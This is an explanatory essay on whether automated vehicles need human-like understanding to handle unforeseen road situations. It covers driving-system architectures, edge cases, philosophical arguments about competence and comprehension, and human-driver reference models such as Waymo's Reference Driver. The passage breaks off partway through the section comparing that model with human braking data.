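# Does driving need human-like understanding? How automated vehicles handle situations nobody anticipated

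## How an automated car decides, and what "understanding" can mean

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of a vehicle's driving within stated limits, with no human driver supervising. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles of such driving in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The system's stated limits are called its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions engineers built it for. The standards body BSI includes geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features in its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its wording from the engineers' association SAE. According to the law firm Sidley, draft UN rules for these systems would also require manufacturers to specify conditions such as speed limits,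 lighting and other road users.

Even within the conditions it was designed for, an automated car meets situations its engineers did not foresee, and researchers disagree about what handling them requires. Some argue that a driver has to understand what is going on. Others reply that this assumes a machine must drive the way a human does, and that data, rules, physical safety checks or help from a remote person can be enough. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about what "understanding" means, since the word covers several abilities, and a system could have some without the others.

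### A parked lorry, stage by stage

Suppose a delivery lorry is stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street with its hazard lights flashing. Traffic is coming the other way, and the only route past the lorry crosses the centre line.

For about two decades, most developers divided the work among separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives their usual order as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. A car like Waymo's uses three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the lorry's shape in three dimensions by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras pick up colour, lettering and the flashing lights. Radar measures the lorry's speed, which is zero, and works through heavy rain and fog. Localisation then finds the car's own position on a detailed map that shows the lanes and the centre line.

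Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in a hand-coded system, the record for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. Later stages receive only what has a field in the record. If the engineers made no field for a lowered tail-lift or a man carrying boxes, the planner receives no information about them, even if the cameras captured them clearly. For this reason, Waymo now lets training determine how to represent each object.

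The car predicts where each object will be over the next several seconds. A lorry that is unloading will stay put for minutes. A lorry at the back of a queue for a red light will move off shortly, and a car that pulls out to pass it will end up on the wrong side of the road beside a line of traffic. The hazard lights, the signal ahead and how long the lorry has stood still all help distinguish the two cases.

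Planning then produces a trajectory, a path with timings for the next few seconds. The car might wait behind the lorry, or wait for a gap and go round it. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a similar distinction, putting deciding whether and when to overtake under "tactical function" and the small corrections that keep the car in its lane under "operational function".

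When a modular car gets the lorry wrong, an engineer can read the output of each stage and find the one that failed. The design is weak where one stage passes information to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may score well on detecting objects and still leave out what the planner needed. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that nobody can write rules for every odd situation, because there is no practical limit to how many can arise.

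An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Early versions output control actions instead of a path. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one that maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Most current models output a trajectory, which Guan and colleagues consider the better interface because engineers can check it for collisions before the car follows it.

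Such a model learns how to handle a parked lorry through training rather than from a written rule. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly has two phases. The first is imitation learning, in which engineers adjust the network until its output matches what human drivers did in a large set of recordings. These will include many drivers who waited behind a parked lorry and then went round it. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the network drives, often in simulation, and is rewarded for wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer human interventions. This phase concentrates on scenes that were scarce in the recordings.

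It is hard to establish what the network has learned from the recordings. It may respond to the hazard lights, or to something that merely accompanied overtaking, such as the car's own low speed. Guan and colleagues call this problem shortcut learning and warn that a jointly trained model can rely on the car's motion or the route signal and make too little use of what the cameras show.

Few systems on the road use purely one design or the other. Tesla came close in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Waymo's approach is in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Waymo model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road features, with a separate layer that checks each trajectory. Newer vision-language-action models also produce text about the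 scene. The choice of design remains in dispute. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has an interest in that view because its competitors are moving towards such systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez interpret the early operational evidence more favourably to end-to-end learning, including in rare scenes.

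### Tests, edge cases and the long tail

Two kinds of test can show in advance how a system will treat the lorry. An open-loop test compares the system's plan with a recording of what a human driver did. If that driver waited four seconds and pulled out, a plan to wait six seconds scores worse than a plan to wait four, though both may be safe. The recorded oncoming cars also move the same way whatever the system plans, which Waymo compares to "stepping into a video replay". In a simulated closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so an oncoming driver may brake when the car edges out.

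Only closed-loop testing exposes errors that compound. A model that drifts slightly from the path a human would take ends up in a position its training data barely covers, drives worse there, and drifts further. Guan and colleagues note that this testing requires heavy computation and that the simulated street may differ from the real one.

The situations that matter most to the dispute are edge cases, which the safety engineer Phil Koopman defines in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as things that training data under-represents or omits. Some are unlike anything in the data, such as a frozen road for a system trained in dry and wet weather. Others fall between two familiar conditions, such as a damp road that the system may arbitrarily treat as fully dry or fully wet. New combinations of ordinary things are harder to rule out. A company can exclude ice from its operational design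 domain, but it can hardly exclude unusual arrangements of pedestrians, poles and signs.

Koopman goes further and says that any mistake not caused by an equipment fault shows, by definition, that the car had met an edge case. Under that definition, the claim that automated cars fail on edge cases could never be false. A more useful, narrower test is whether the situation was missing or scarce in the data engineers trained the system on or the conditions they designed it for.

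The long tail, or heavy tail, is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together frequent enough to matter. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind at random once per 100 million miles on average. A fleet will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Yet after 200 million miles, it will have met each kind only twice on average, and about 1,350 kinds (a share of e⁻²) will not have appeared.

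### Three senses of understanding

A car can treat the parked lorry largely as an obstacle, but in other scenes the right behaviour depends on what things mean. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the car should turn round or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. A more everyday example from Koopman is better for distinguishing the senses of "understanding", because two scenes with nearly the same contents call for different behaviour.

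In one scene, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign that is fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, and a detector that lists objects could return the same three for both scenes.

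**Reliable response**, the weakest sense, is acting correctly across a situation and its variations, by whatever means. To test for it, testers would run the car past the worker many times and change the scene, using ordinary clothes instead of a high-visibility jacket, road works hidden round a corner, or poor light. They could add related cases that Koopman lists, such as a school crossing guard's paddle hanging loosely at the guard's side, which drivers should disregard, or a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. They would score the car only on how often it acted correctly, so a gigantic table of scenes and responses would pass if it covered enough scenes.

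**Causal grasp** further requires the system to represent what in the scene makes the action right, and what would change if the scene changed. The car should stay stopped because the worker controls the sign. The worker usually wears a bright jacket, but the jacket gives the worker no authority. Matched pairs of scenes can test whether a system is responding to the worker's control of the sign or to the jacket. If the worker wears a grey coat instead, the car should still wait. If the worker wears the bright jacket but the sign's pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then proceed. A system that has learned to stay put whenever a bright jacket appears beside a stop sign gets both scenes wrong, even though it handled every ordinary road works it met correctly.

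Behaviour gives only indirect evidence, because a developer could train a system on thousands of such pairs until it passed them without any general representation of who controls what. Success on pairs unlike those in training is stronger evidence. An experimenter could also get stronger evidence by altering whatever in the network represents "the person is holding the pole" and checking whether the plan changes accordingly.

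**Human-like understanding** is knowing what people, objects and signs are for, the way someone who lives among them does. Such a person knows that the worker stops one stream of cars because another is using the only open lane. That knowledge applies even in scenes that look very different: the worker beckons the car forward with the sign tucked under one arm, still showing "stop"; the worker drops the sign and runs off the road; or the sign leans against a van at lunchtime with nobody near it. A car would give evidence of human-like understanding if it acted sensibly in a wide range of such situations without having rehearsed any of them, and if it could also use the same knowledge for things other than driving, such as explaining why the worker is there or guessing what will happen when the shift ends.

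Having the strongest of these abilities does not guarantee having the weakest. A driver who knows exactly what the worker is doing but is looking at a phone may still drive through the sign. The dispute is over whether a machine can respond reliably without the other two abilities.

### Anthropomorphisation, and the question in two parts

"Anthropomorphisation" also has two uses in vehicle design. The first concerns human-like appearance and manner, such as a character on the dashboard. Hardin (2026) stresses in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that such characters are separate from the system that drives. This use has no bearing on how a car handles a rare event. The second is describing or designing a machine driver as if it had to think like a human driver.

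Proposals of the second kind have come up repeatedly. *Designing Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) recommends building emotions and social norms into the vehicle's fundamental design, but calls the way to do this "still debatable". *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) suggests giving cars the ability to infer what people believe and feel. The paper offers this as a conjecture to explain why passengers rated an AI driver as less human, so it concerns passengers' comfort more than safety in strange situations.

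*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sorts driving tasks into three levels. The lowest is sensing and control, the middle is direct interaction with other road users, such as braking when the car in front brakes, and the highest is driving as a member of society. Yu, Sun and colleagues write that full autonomy at the highest level requires a system to emulate the advanced cognitive abilities of a human driver. In their example, a ball rolls into the road and the car should infer that a child may follow. But a car could respond reliably in that scene without representing a child at all, if it slows for balls because the drivers in its training data did.

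Everyday descriptions blur the same distinction. Waymo says on its website that its driver "understands" how a car moves differently from a cyclist, but what can be observed is that the software predicts different paths for the two. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that, as a result, people may take a car that keeps its lane well for an excellent driver until it fails to handle a bicyclist or a lane division. A machine can be compared with a person without attributing understanding to it. The first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This standard concerns behaviour, so a machine could meet it by reasoning in any way or without reasoning at all. Still,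 calling the view that driving needs human-like understanding "anthropomorphic" does not refute it, since it could turn out that only a system that reasons much as people do will cope.

This raises the questions of whether driving needs understanding and whether a system without it can become reliable on rare cases. If "understanding" means reliable response, driving trivially needs it, because everyone wants the car to act correctly, so the first question matters only for causal grasp and human-like understanding. The two questions can also have different answers. Perhaps enough examples could in principle substitute for a grasp of what road works are, but no company will ever collect enough. Driving would then not strictly need understanding, but a car without it would stay unreliable. Or perhaps some moments do require understanding, and a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who answers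 queries from the car, can supply it in time. The service as a whole could then be reliable even if the car alone would not be.

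## The argument that unexpected situations call for understanding

The view that a car must understand what is going on rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Situations that nobody foresaw will always occur.
2. The right action in such a situation depends on what the situation means, and not only on where things are.
3. Only a system that understands can work out that meaning.
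4. So a system without understanding will fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

Few people have defended the whole argument. Most of the writers below argue for one premise, and some who give the best examples for the second premise do not endorse the third.

### Why there will always be something new

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why engineers cannot predict everything an autonomous system will meet. People will invent new objects after the car is on the road, and its owner may not install the update that covers them. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money. A successful product ends up in places its developers do not know. Conditions and road users combine in exponentially many ways, so no tool can test them all. Finally, attackers look for the weaknesses that developers did not prepare for.

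If a street scene had only 40 features that could each be present or absent, such as rain, a cyclist or a dead traffic light, there would be 2⁴⁰ possible scenes, or about 1.1 trillion. Most of them would not pose a new problem, though, because a driver who can handle a cyclist and a dead traffic light separately can usually handle both together.

The first premise is trivially true in one sense, because no two drives match in every detail. But the argument requires that cars keep encountering situations in which the response that engineers wrote, or that training produced, is wrong. New inventions and attackers make this likely anywhere. Combinations of familiar things make it likely only when the combination changes what the car should do, as when a worker picks up a stop sign. Nobody can settle by argument how often this happens, because it depends on how many rare hazards there are and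 how frequently each occurs.

### Why the same blocked lane calls for different actions

In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, described his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where cars park on both sides of narrow one-way streets and nobody can get past a stopped vehicle. What a driver should do there depends on why the vehicle stopped. A driver behind a rubbish truck should keep well back, because the crew are running round to the rear with heavy bins, and then take the first side street, because the truck will stop again every few yards. A parcel van is unlikely to stop again soon, so it makes sense to wait and then follow it. A driver who is texting, often recognisable by the tilt of the head, will move after a gentle toot. Tooting at someone helping a frail person into a car outside a care home would be rude and distressing. A planner that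 received only positions and speeds would get the same input in all four cases, a stationary vehicle with no room to pass.

Gestures also raise the question of who has the authority to direct a car. Brooks thinks a car should probably obey a police officer who waves it onto the pavement to get round an obstacle, but probably not a delivery driver who makes the same gesture because he wants the car behind him to stop honking.

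*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) draws on film of real streets. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, who were social scientists at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, regard all movement through traffic as a social act. In one sequence, two women step off the kerb, then slow down, look round and point. The waiting driver works out that they are together and deciding where to go, and drives on. In a picture taken from a moving car in California, a woman takes a large step into the street behind a parked car. An algorithm that treats her as a moving object would register a possible collision, but a human viewer takes her for the parked car's driver, walking round to the left front door.

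A small change to that last scene shows how much depends on background knowledge. Many American postal vans have the steering wheel on the right. If the woman stepped out from behind one, she would probably not be heading for the driver's door, so an approaching car should be ready for her to cross.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a simpler list in an *Aeon* essay, quoted in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…*. A driver can run over a paper bag or a tumbleweed but should swerve round broken glass, stop for a dog, and carry on towards a flock of pigeons because they will fly off. The driver might also drive through a pile of snow but steer round a snowman. Writing later in *Science*, Mitchell recalled a Tesla user whose car kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. A billboard beside the road showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

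How strongly these examples support the second premise depends on what counts as the right action. If the action only has to be safe, a car could often ignore what a situation means. It could wait silently behind every stopped vehicle in Brooks's street and steer round snowmen and piles of snow alike. Brooks mostly objects that such a car would be slow and clumsy and that people would turn against it.

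Sometimes, however, the cautious action is wrong. Braking hard for a billboard risks a collision from behind. At a junction near his home, Brooks once found roadworks blocking the only legal way out, so an empty car that obeyed every law would have stayed there while other empty cars queued behind it. Marron and colleagues open their paper with a picture of motorists in Japan in 2011 who made U-turns when they met a tsunami wave. Stopping could have killed them. The premise therefore holds for safety in a limited number of cases and for acceptable driving in many more.

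### Whether only understanding will do

The third premise has less support. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to asserting it in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (2023). Marcus holds that machine learning works to the extent that new situations resemble the training data, so the safety of driverless cars depends too much on data and not enough on reasoning. In a 2016 interview, he gave the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still reason that there are many people around and that it is best to stop and wait. A car may fail to recognise the crowd because it does not match the car's records for individual pedestrians.

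The incidents Marcus cites do not show that the cars failed because they couldn't reason. One driverless car got stuck in concrete within a week of California regulators allowing two companies to operate around the clock across San Francisco. A better detector or a stricter rule about roadworks might have prevented that just as well. Ten other cars stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre, which looks more like a communications failure than a failure of understanding. Marcus also acknowledges that snow and rain, two of his examples in 2016, had become less of a problem by 2023, though he thought the cars still relied too heavily on data. He answers that there is always something new, but this repeats the first premise and leaves open whether the remaining cases need a different method or more of the same one.

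Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin also argue that a computer program has no judgement, so engineers must specify in advance how it should act in every possible situation, which is easy in chess and close to impossible on a street. This was a fair objection to the hand-written planners of 2016. It does not apply directly to an end-to-end model, because nobody specifies its responses in this way, but the model may still have gaps where its training recordings include few examples.

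In *Autonomous Vehicles that Cooperate and Understand*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2021) attribute the difficulties of automated cars to a limited ability to "understand" and "manage" traffic situations. They design a car with "minimal machine consciousness", meaning that it maintains an abstract model of itself and its surroundings and derives its actions from that model. Smart roadside equipment would send the car any information its own sensors could not supply.

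They define machine understanding as a relation between the car and its situation that must provably give the car the abilities it needs to handle that situation in line with its purpose. By this definition, a car that cannot handle a situation does not understand it, whatever the cause, even a missing sensor. "Limited understanding" therefore describes the failures of automated cars without explaining them.

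Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, is more tentative. She reports on a 2018 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, where thirty researchers shared the intuition that AI systems lack human-like understanding and that this limits their reliability. Mitchell herself writes only that the lack "may underlie" the limits. She and her fellow organisers had also asked the participants how far a system needs to understand a situation to perform reliably outside its training. They were treating the third premise as an open question, even though they had every reason to find it attractive.

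### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) argued in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* that competence does not require comprehension. One of his examples is a cuckoo chick, which gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick does not need to know why it does this, because natural selection shaped the behaviour. Dennett finds the same pattern in Alan Turing's work. The people who did scientific calculations before electronic computers knew what arithmetic was, but Turing showed that a machine could do the calculations perfectly without knowing this.

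Both examples refute the general claim that acting appropriately requires understanding the reason for the action, but it is less clear that they apply to a car in a strange situation. The cuckoo's routine developed through a very long process of trial and error, and it works because each nest is much like the last. Such routines fail when circumstances change, as when host birds keep feeding a chick that is not theirs. An adding machine can correctly do sums that nobody has done before, but only because one short procedure covers every possible sum. Driving situations that nobody anticipated don't closely repeat earlier ones, and no complete procedure covers them all.

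Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and that competence does not always stay separate from it. In his view, the more a machine can do, the less persuasive it is to insist that it comprehends nothing.

Brooks, whose street scenes support the second premise, had earlier built robots that are evidence against the third. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots made of parallel parts, each of which linked perception directly to action instead of passing information to a central system. The robots worked in ordinary offices without supervision. Brooks was arguing against the assumption that a robot needs a complete, objective model of the world with an entry for every object. Critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all, a reading he later rejected, according to the review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical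 Perspective*.

The robot and street examples do not contradict each other, because a robot can avoid people in a corridor without working out why they are standing there, while a driver behind a rubbish truck benefits from knowing what the truck will do next. In 2017 Brooks was concerned about how many such situations a car would have to recognise and how long that would take, and a system might recognise them all without understanding them as a person does.

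Some social behaviour is also simple enough to program. At an American four-way stop, cars go in the order they arrive. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin noticed that drivers often go out of turn by slipping through while the car whose turn it is blocks the one that should go next. Other people accept this, and the researchers called it piggybacking. Nissan's engineers were eager to adopt it because their software already tracked the queue and whether the path was clear. Cefkin has since co-written *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), which describes good driving in terms of the behaviour people expect of a vehicle. Like the UN's standard, it doesn't specify how the vehicle should produce that behaviour internally.

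Marron and colleagues argue that unforeseen events will never stop, but that machines can cope with them. Several of their remedies require very little knowledge of what is happening. A car could slow down whenever it cannot classify a scene, or ask a person for help, as Koopman also recommends. It could also copy other cars, for example by joining a long queue when its own lane is suspiciously empty. Some of the motorists in Japan probably turned round because everyone else did, without seeing the wave themselves.

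Other remedies on their list still require some understanding of the situation. They propose the rule "When sensing danger, get away", but leave it to "separate definitions" to determine which sensor readings count as danger. Writing those definitions is most of the difficulty. Slowing down when a scene makes no sense does not help if the system confidently misreads the scene, as the Tesla apparently did with the billboard. They also want the system to have general knowledge of the world, such as that people start moving on their own and boxes do not. Their paper is therefore evidence that a car can handle some surprises without understanding, but they do not propose to do without it altogether.

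A different objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of the AI critique *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Dreyfus held that skilled people mostly do not deliberate. An experienced driver slows for a bend without weighing options, and only a beginner thinks about rules. If he was right, "working out" what a situation means is a poor description of what good human drivers do, and there is less reason to demand it of a machine. But he also thought that human skill grows out of having a body and living among other people, so his account still involves something very like human-like understanding, even without explicit reasoning. His account also fits familiar roads better than the unfamiliar ones the argument is about.

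### Where "understanding" changes its sense

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding." In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about naming programs after mental powers. He wrote that someone who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 performs some part of understanding. Mitchell later revived the passage, and the blogger levon003 (2023) reproduces it in *wishful mnemonics*.

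The same substitution is useful here. If only a system with G0034 can work out what a situation means, supporters of the third premise have to explain what G0034 is. Similarly, when Marcus, a critic of machine learning, describes the systems as "just memorizing," he is naming a mechanism, and he would need to show that the systems use it.

A little notation shows where the argument has a gap. Let *s* be a situation, *m(s)* what it means, and *g* the rule that gives the right action once the meaning is known. According to the second premise, the right action is *g(m(s))*. The car has only its sensor data, *x(s)*, and computes some function *f* of that data. To act correctly, it needs

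*f(x(s)) = g(m(s))*

in the situations it meets. Nothing in the equation requires the computation of *f* to pass through *m*. The car's action has to vary with the meaning, but it does not follow that the car has to grasp the meaning. Nor is the meaning wholly hidden from a camera. It must leave some trace in what is visible, or human drivers could not respond to it either. Brooks can tell that a driver is texting from the angle of the head, and a network could learn to toot at that angle.

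The argument therefore needs the further claim that no *f* will match *g(m(s))* across unforeseen situations unless the system also understands. How plausible this is depends on what "understanding" means.

The claim that unexpected situations call for understanding is true by definition if "understanding" means responding reliably, and the conclusion then tells us nothing new. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's definition comes close to this. If "understanding" means human-like understanding, the conclusion would be important, but the street scenes do not establish it. To drive well behind the rubbish truck, a car has to register that the truck will keep stopping and that people will be moving about behind it, but it does not have to understand why households throw things away.

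The argument is strongest when understanding means grasping causes. A system that represents which seat the woman is walking to still has the information it needs when the parked vehicle is a postal van, whereas a system that relies on surface cues is likely to go wrong. But this is a prediction about how different systems generalise, and it needs to be confirmed by experiments.

The original argument seems stronger than this because readers can easily shift between senses of "understanding" without noticing. The examples supporting the second premise show that a car must respond reliably to what is happening. But they describe what an observant person notices and knows, so by the conclusion the reader is thinking of human-like understanding.

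In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell doubts that there is one notion of real understanding and mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types. She says language models can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it. If a system can have one ability without another like this, "a system without understanding" could describe several kinds of machine, and the argument that unexpected situations call for understanding has to be made separately for each ability.

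### Familiar things in new combinations

Defenders of the argument can accept much of this and still have a good reply. A surface cue works because it has accompanied a certain meaning in the past, and it is most likely to mislead when familiar things appear in a new combination. The sheriff, the stop sign and the billboard were all ordinary, but the sign was only a picture. Anyone who knows what stop signs are for can tell that a picture of one in an advertisement gives no instruction. A system that has learned only which sights go with stopping would need examples of such advertisements, then of stop signs on T-shirts, and so on for each new case. On this view, only knowledge of what things are for carries over to combinations that nobody has recorded.

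Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, trace this knowledge to childhood. They retell a story from the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li about a program that wrote captions for photographs. It described a tourist's picture of a Spanish square as a man riding a horse down a street, but the man and horse were bronze. Stefik and Price say people laugh at the caption because they grew up with toy animals and public statues and know that a real horse would not stand still on a pedestal. They propose that machines should learn as children do, by acting in the world and dealing with people.

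The captioning program dates from about 2015, so its mistake is weak evidence about current models. Stefik and Price also concede that machines that learn in this childlike way have not surpassed the abilities of a pre-toddler. Nobody can yet put one in a car to test whether it would handle a strange scene better.

The reply is convincing as a defence of causal grasp, but less convincing as a defence of human-like understanding. To deal with the billboard, a car has to represent the difference between a sign and a picture of a sign. It might even manage with just a check on the sign's size, height and distance from the road, which involves no meaning. A defender can answer that any such check fixes only one case, and that the next case will depend on some fact nobody thought to include. The best reason for wanting human-like understanding is that nobody can list in advance which facts about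 ordinary life will matter on the road.

Two points count against this argument. A car needs only an acceptable action in each new combination of circumstances, not the best one, and human drivers do not always find an acceptable one either. Machines can also now learn from a wider range of material. A system trained only on driving footage has examples of snowmen, parades and wet concrete only if a car has filmed them, but the text and images that developers use to train language models include many examples of all three. Mitchell now says, referring particularly to mathematics, that she does not know how to talk about transfer to new areas when a model has trained on everything. However, knowledge from such sources may not lead a car to steer correctly.

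### What would count against each premise

The first premise would give the argument little support if a fleet stopped encountering new kinds of problems. Engineers could track how often, per million miles, a car responded wrongly to an event unlike any earlier one. If that rate fell almost to zero in one city and stayed there through new seasons, new types of vehicle and deliberate attempts to fool the cars, unforeseen situations would no longer matter much in that city. The engineers would have to decide beforehand how similar two events must be to count as alike, because anyone can make an event look new or old by describing it in more or less detail.

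To test the second premise, researchers could build two versions of the same system, one with full information and one that receives only the position, size and speed of each object, with no categories, lettering or gestures. They would run both in closed-loop tests through scenes absent from training. If the version with less information did equally well, the meaning of those scenes would have made no practical difference. They should score collisions and needless obstruction separately, since meaning may matter much more for one than for the other.

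The third premise is the hardest to test, because a defender can respond to any success by saying that the car must have understood. Defenders would have to say in advance which sense of understanding they mean. A system that drove reliably through a wide range of unrehearsed scenes but could not explain why a road worker was there would be enough to refute the human-like version. The causal version would be in doubt if a car kept passing matched pairs unlike any in its training and researchers could show that some simpler cue had produced its correct answers. Failing to find a representation of who holds the sign would be weak evidence against the causal version, because researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

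Such tests also need controls. Mitchell describes an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers and did just as well when experimenters withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away. Testers of automated vehicles could similarly blank out the worker's hands in the camera images. If the car still waited at the signs that workers were holding and drove on from the fixed ones, it would be using some cue other than the worker's grip on the pole. The testers could then look for that cue and build scenes in which it was misleading.

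## Human drivers as the model and the yardstick

People who argue that unexpected situations call for understanding assume that human drivers can handle them. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how drivers avoid danger, and companies and regulators now use descriptions of human drivers to judge automated ones.

### Room to steer and room to stop

Much of this work goes back to Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*. They described driving as steering through a "field of safe travel", defined as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". Kerbs, parked cars and pedestrians limit this field, and it changes shape as the car moves. They also defined a minimum stopping zone, the stretch of road the car would cover if the driver braked as hard as possible. Dividing the length of the field by the length of the zone gives the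 field-zone ratio, which is the driver's margin for braking.

Suppose the road is clear for 50 metres and the car can slow by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 mph the stopping zone is about 13 metres long, so the ratio of clear road to stopping zone is nearly 4. At 60 mph the zone is four times as long, about 51 metres, and the driver can no longer stop within the clear stretch. Gibson and Crooks thought driving begins to feel dangerous as the zone approaches the size of the field. They also doubted that better brakes alone would make driving safer, because drivers learn the new stopping distance and return to their old ratio. Engineers can keep an automated car's margin fixed even when its brakes improve.

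In this account the field exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, and skill is a matter of how accurately the driver perceives it. The theory stayed mostly qualitative, and its one number is the field-zone ratio, as Shavit (2026) points out in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*. Engineers have since added others. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes "risk fields", which give planning software a level of danger for each point on the road. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, Johnson, Engström and Victor calculate whether a driver can still avoid a collision, given what the car can physically do and what other road users could foreseeably do.

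Some of what drivers do seems to require little knowledge. The psychologist David Lee argued that a driver could time braking without knowing the distance or speed of the object ahead. An object of width *W* at distance *d* fills a visual angle of roughly *W/d*. If the car closes on it at a steady speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about *Wv/d²*. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and leaves *d/v*, the time left before a collision. The driver doesn't have to know what the object is either. Knowledge matters more for judging the extent of the field, as with the woman stepping out from behind a postal van.

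### When the clock starts

In a laboratory, reaction time is the time between a light coming on and the participant pressing a pedal. Traffic often has no such clear starting point. A car in the next lane may drift towards the line, touch it, and then cut in, so the measured reaction time depends on which of those moments the researcher picks as the start.

In 2022 Johan Engström and colleagues, a group that included Waymo researchers, proposed measuring reaction time from the moment the evidence first conflicts with what the driver expected. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises the idea, the driver then accumulates surprising evidence until there is enough to justify a response. Reaction time is short when a threat develops quickly, because the evidence arrives quickly, and long when the threat is slow and ambiguous, even if the driver is paying full attention.

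Waymo used this idea in NIEON, a model whose name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. NIEON estimates when such a driver would react. Waymo (2026) has introduced a successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also simulates what the driver would do, including braking, swerving or both.

### How the Reference Driver computes surprise

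*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in full. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to observe what they expect and prefer. A fish, for instance, expects and prefers to feel water around it. The model's driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, use the controls gently, keep a safe margin and avoid collisions.

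The model runs in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, it estimates the other vehicle's position from its visual angle and the growth of that angle. It cannot detect growth below a threshold taken from research on human vision. It then generates 75 possible futures for the other vehicle over the next six seconds. Most of these follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane, until the vehicle starts to break them. From then on, the model also gives weight to any physically possible path.

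Next it scores its current plan against those futures. A collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second costs 10,000 points, driving on a lane boundary costs 1,000 and leaving the road costs 15,000. If *B* is the best score any plan could get over the six seconds and *V(t)* is the expected score of the current plan, the surprise at step *t* is

*ε(t) = B − V(t)*

and the accumulated evidence for changing the plan is

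*E(t) = E(t − 1) + λε(t)*.

The constant *λ* determines how fast evidence builds up. When *E* reaches 1, the model drops its plan, samples new ones and adopts the best it finds. In an invented example, a driver facing a faint threat that adds 0.05 to *E* per step takes four seconds to re-plan, compared with 0.4 seconds for a threat that adds 0.5.

In one published simulation, the model follows another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The car ahead brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence. A further 0.2 seconds represents the time a human driver needs to move a foot from one pedal to the other, which brings the total reaction time to 1.4 seconds.

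"Surprise" is defined narrowly here, as how far the current plan's score falls short of the best possible score. McDermott's warning about naming programs after mental powers applies to this term, but a match with how people behave can justify it.

### How closely it matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of emergency. For the one in which a car ahead brakes suddenly, they ran 896 simulations and compared them with a published meta-analysis of brake reaction times and with recordings of real braking in the United States and Africa. Like people, the model took longer to react when the gap to the car in front was longer, and braked harder when a collision was closer.

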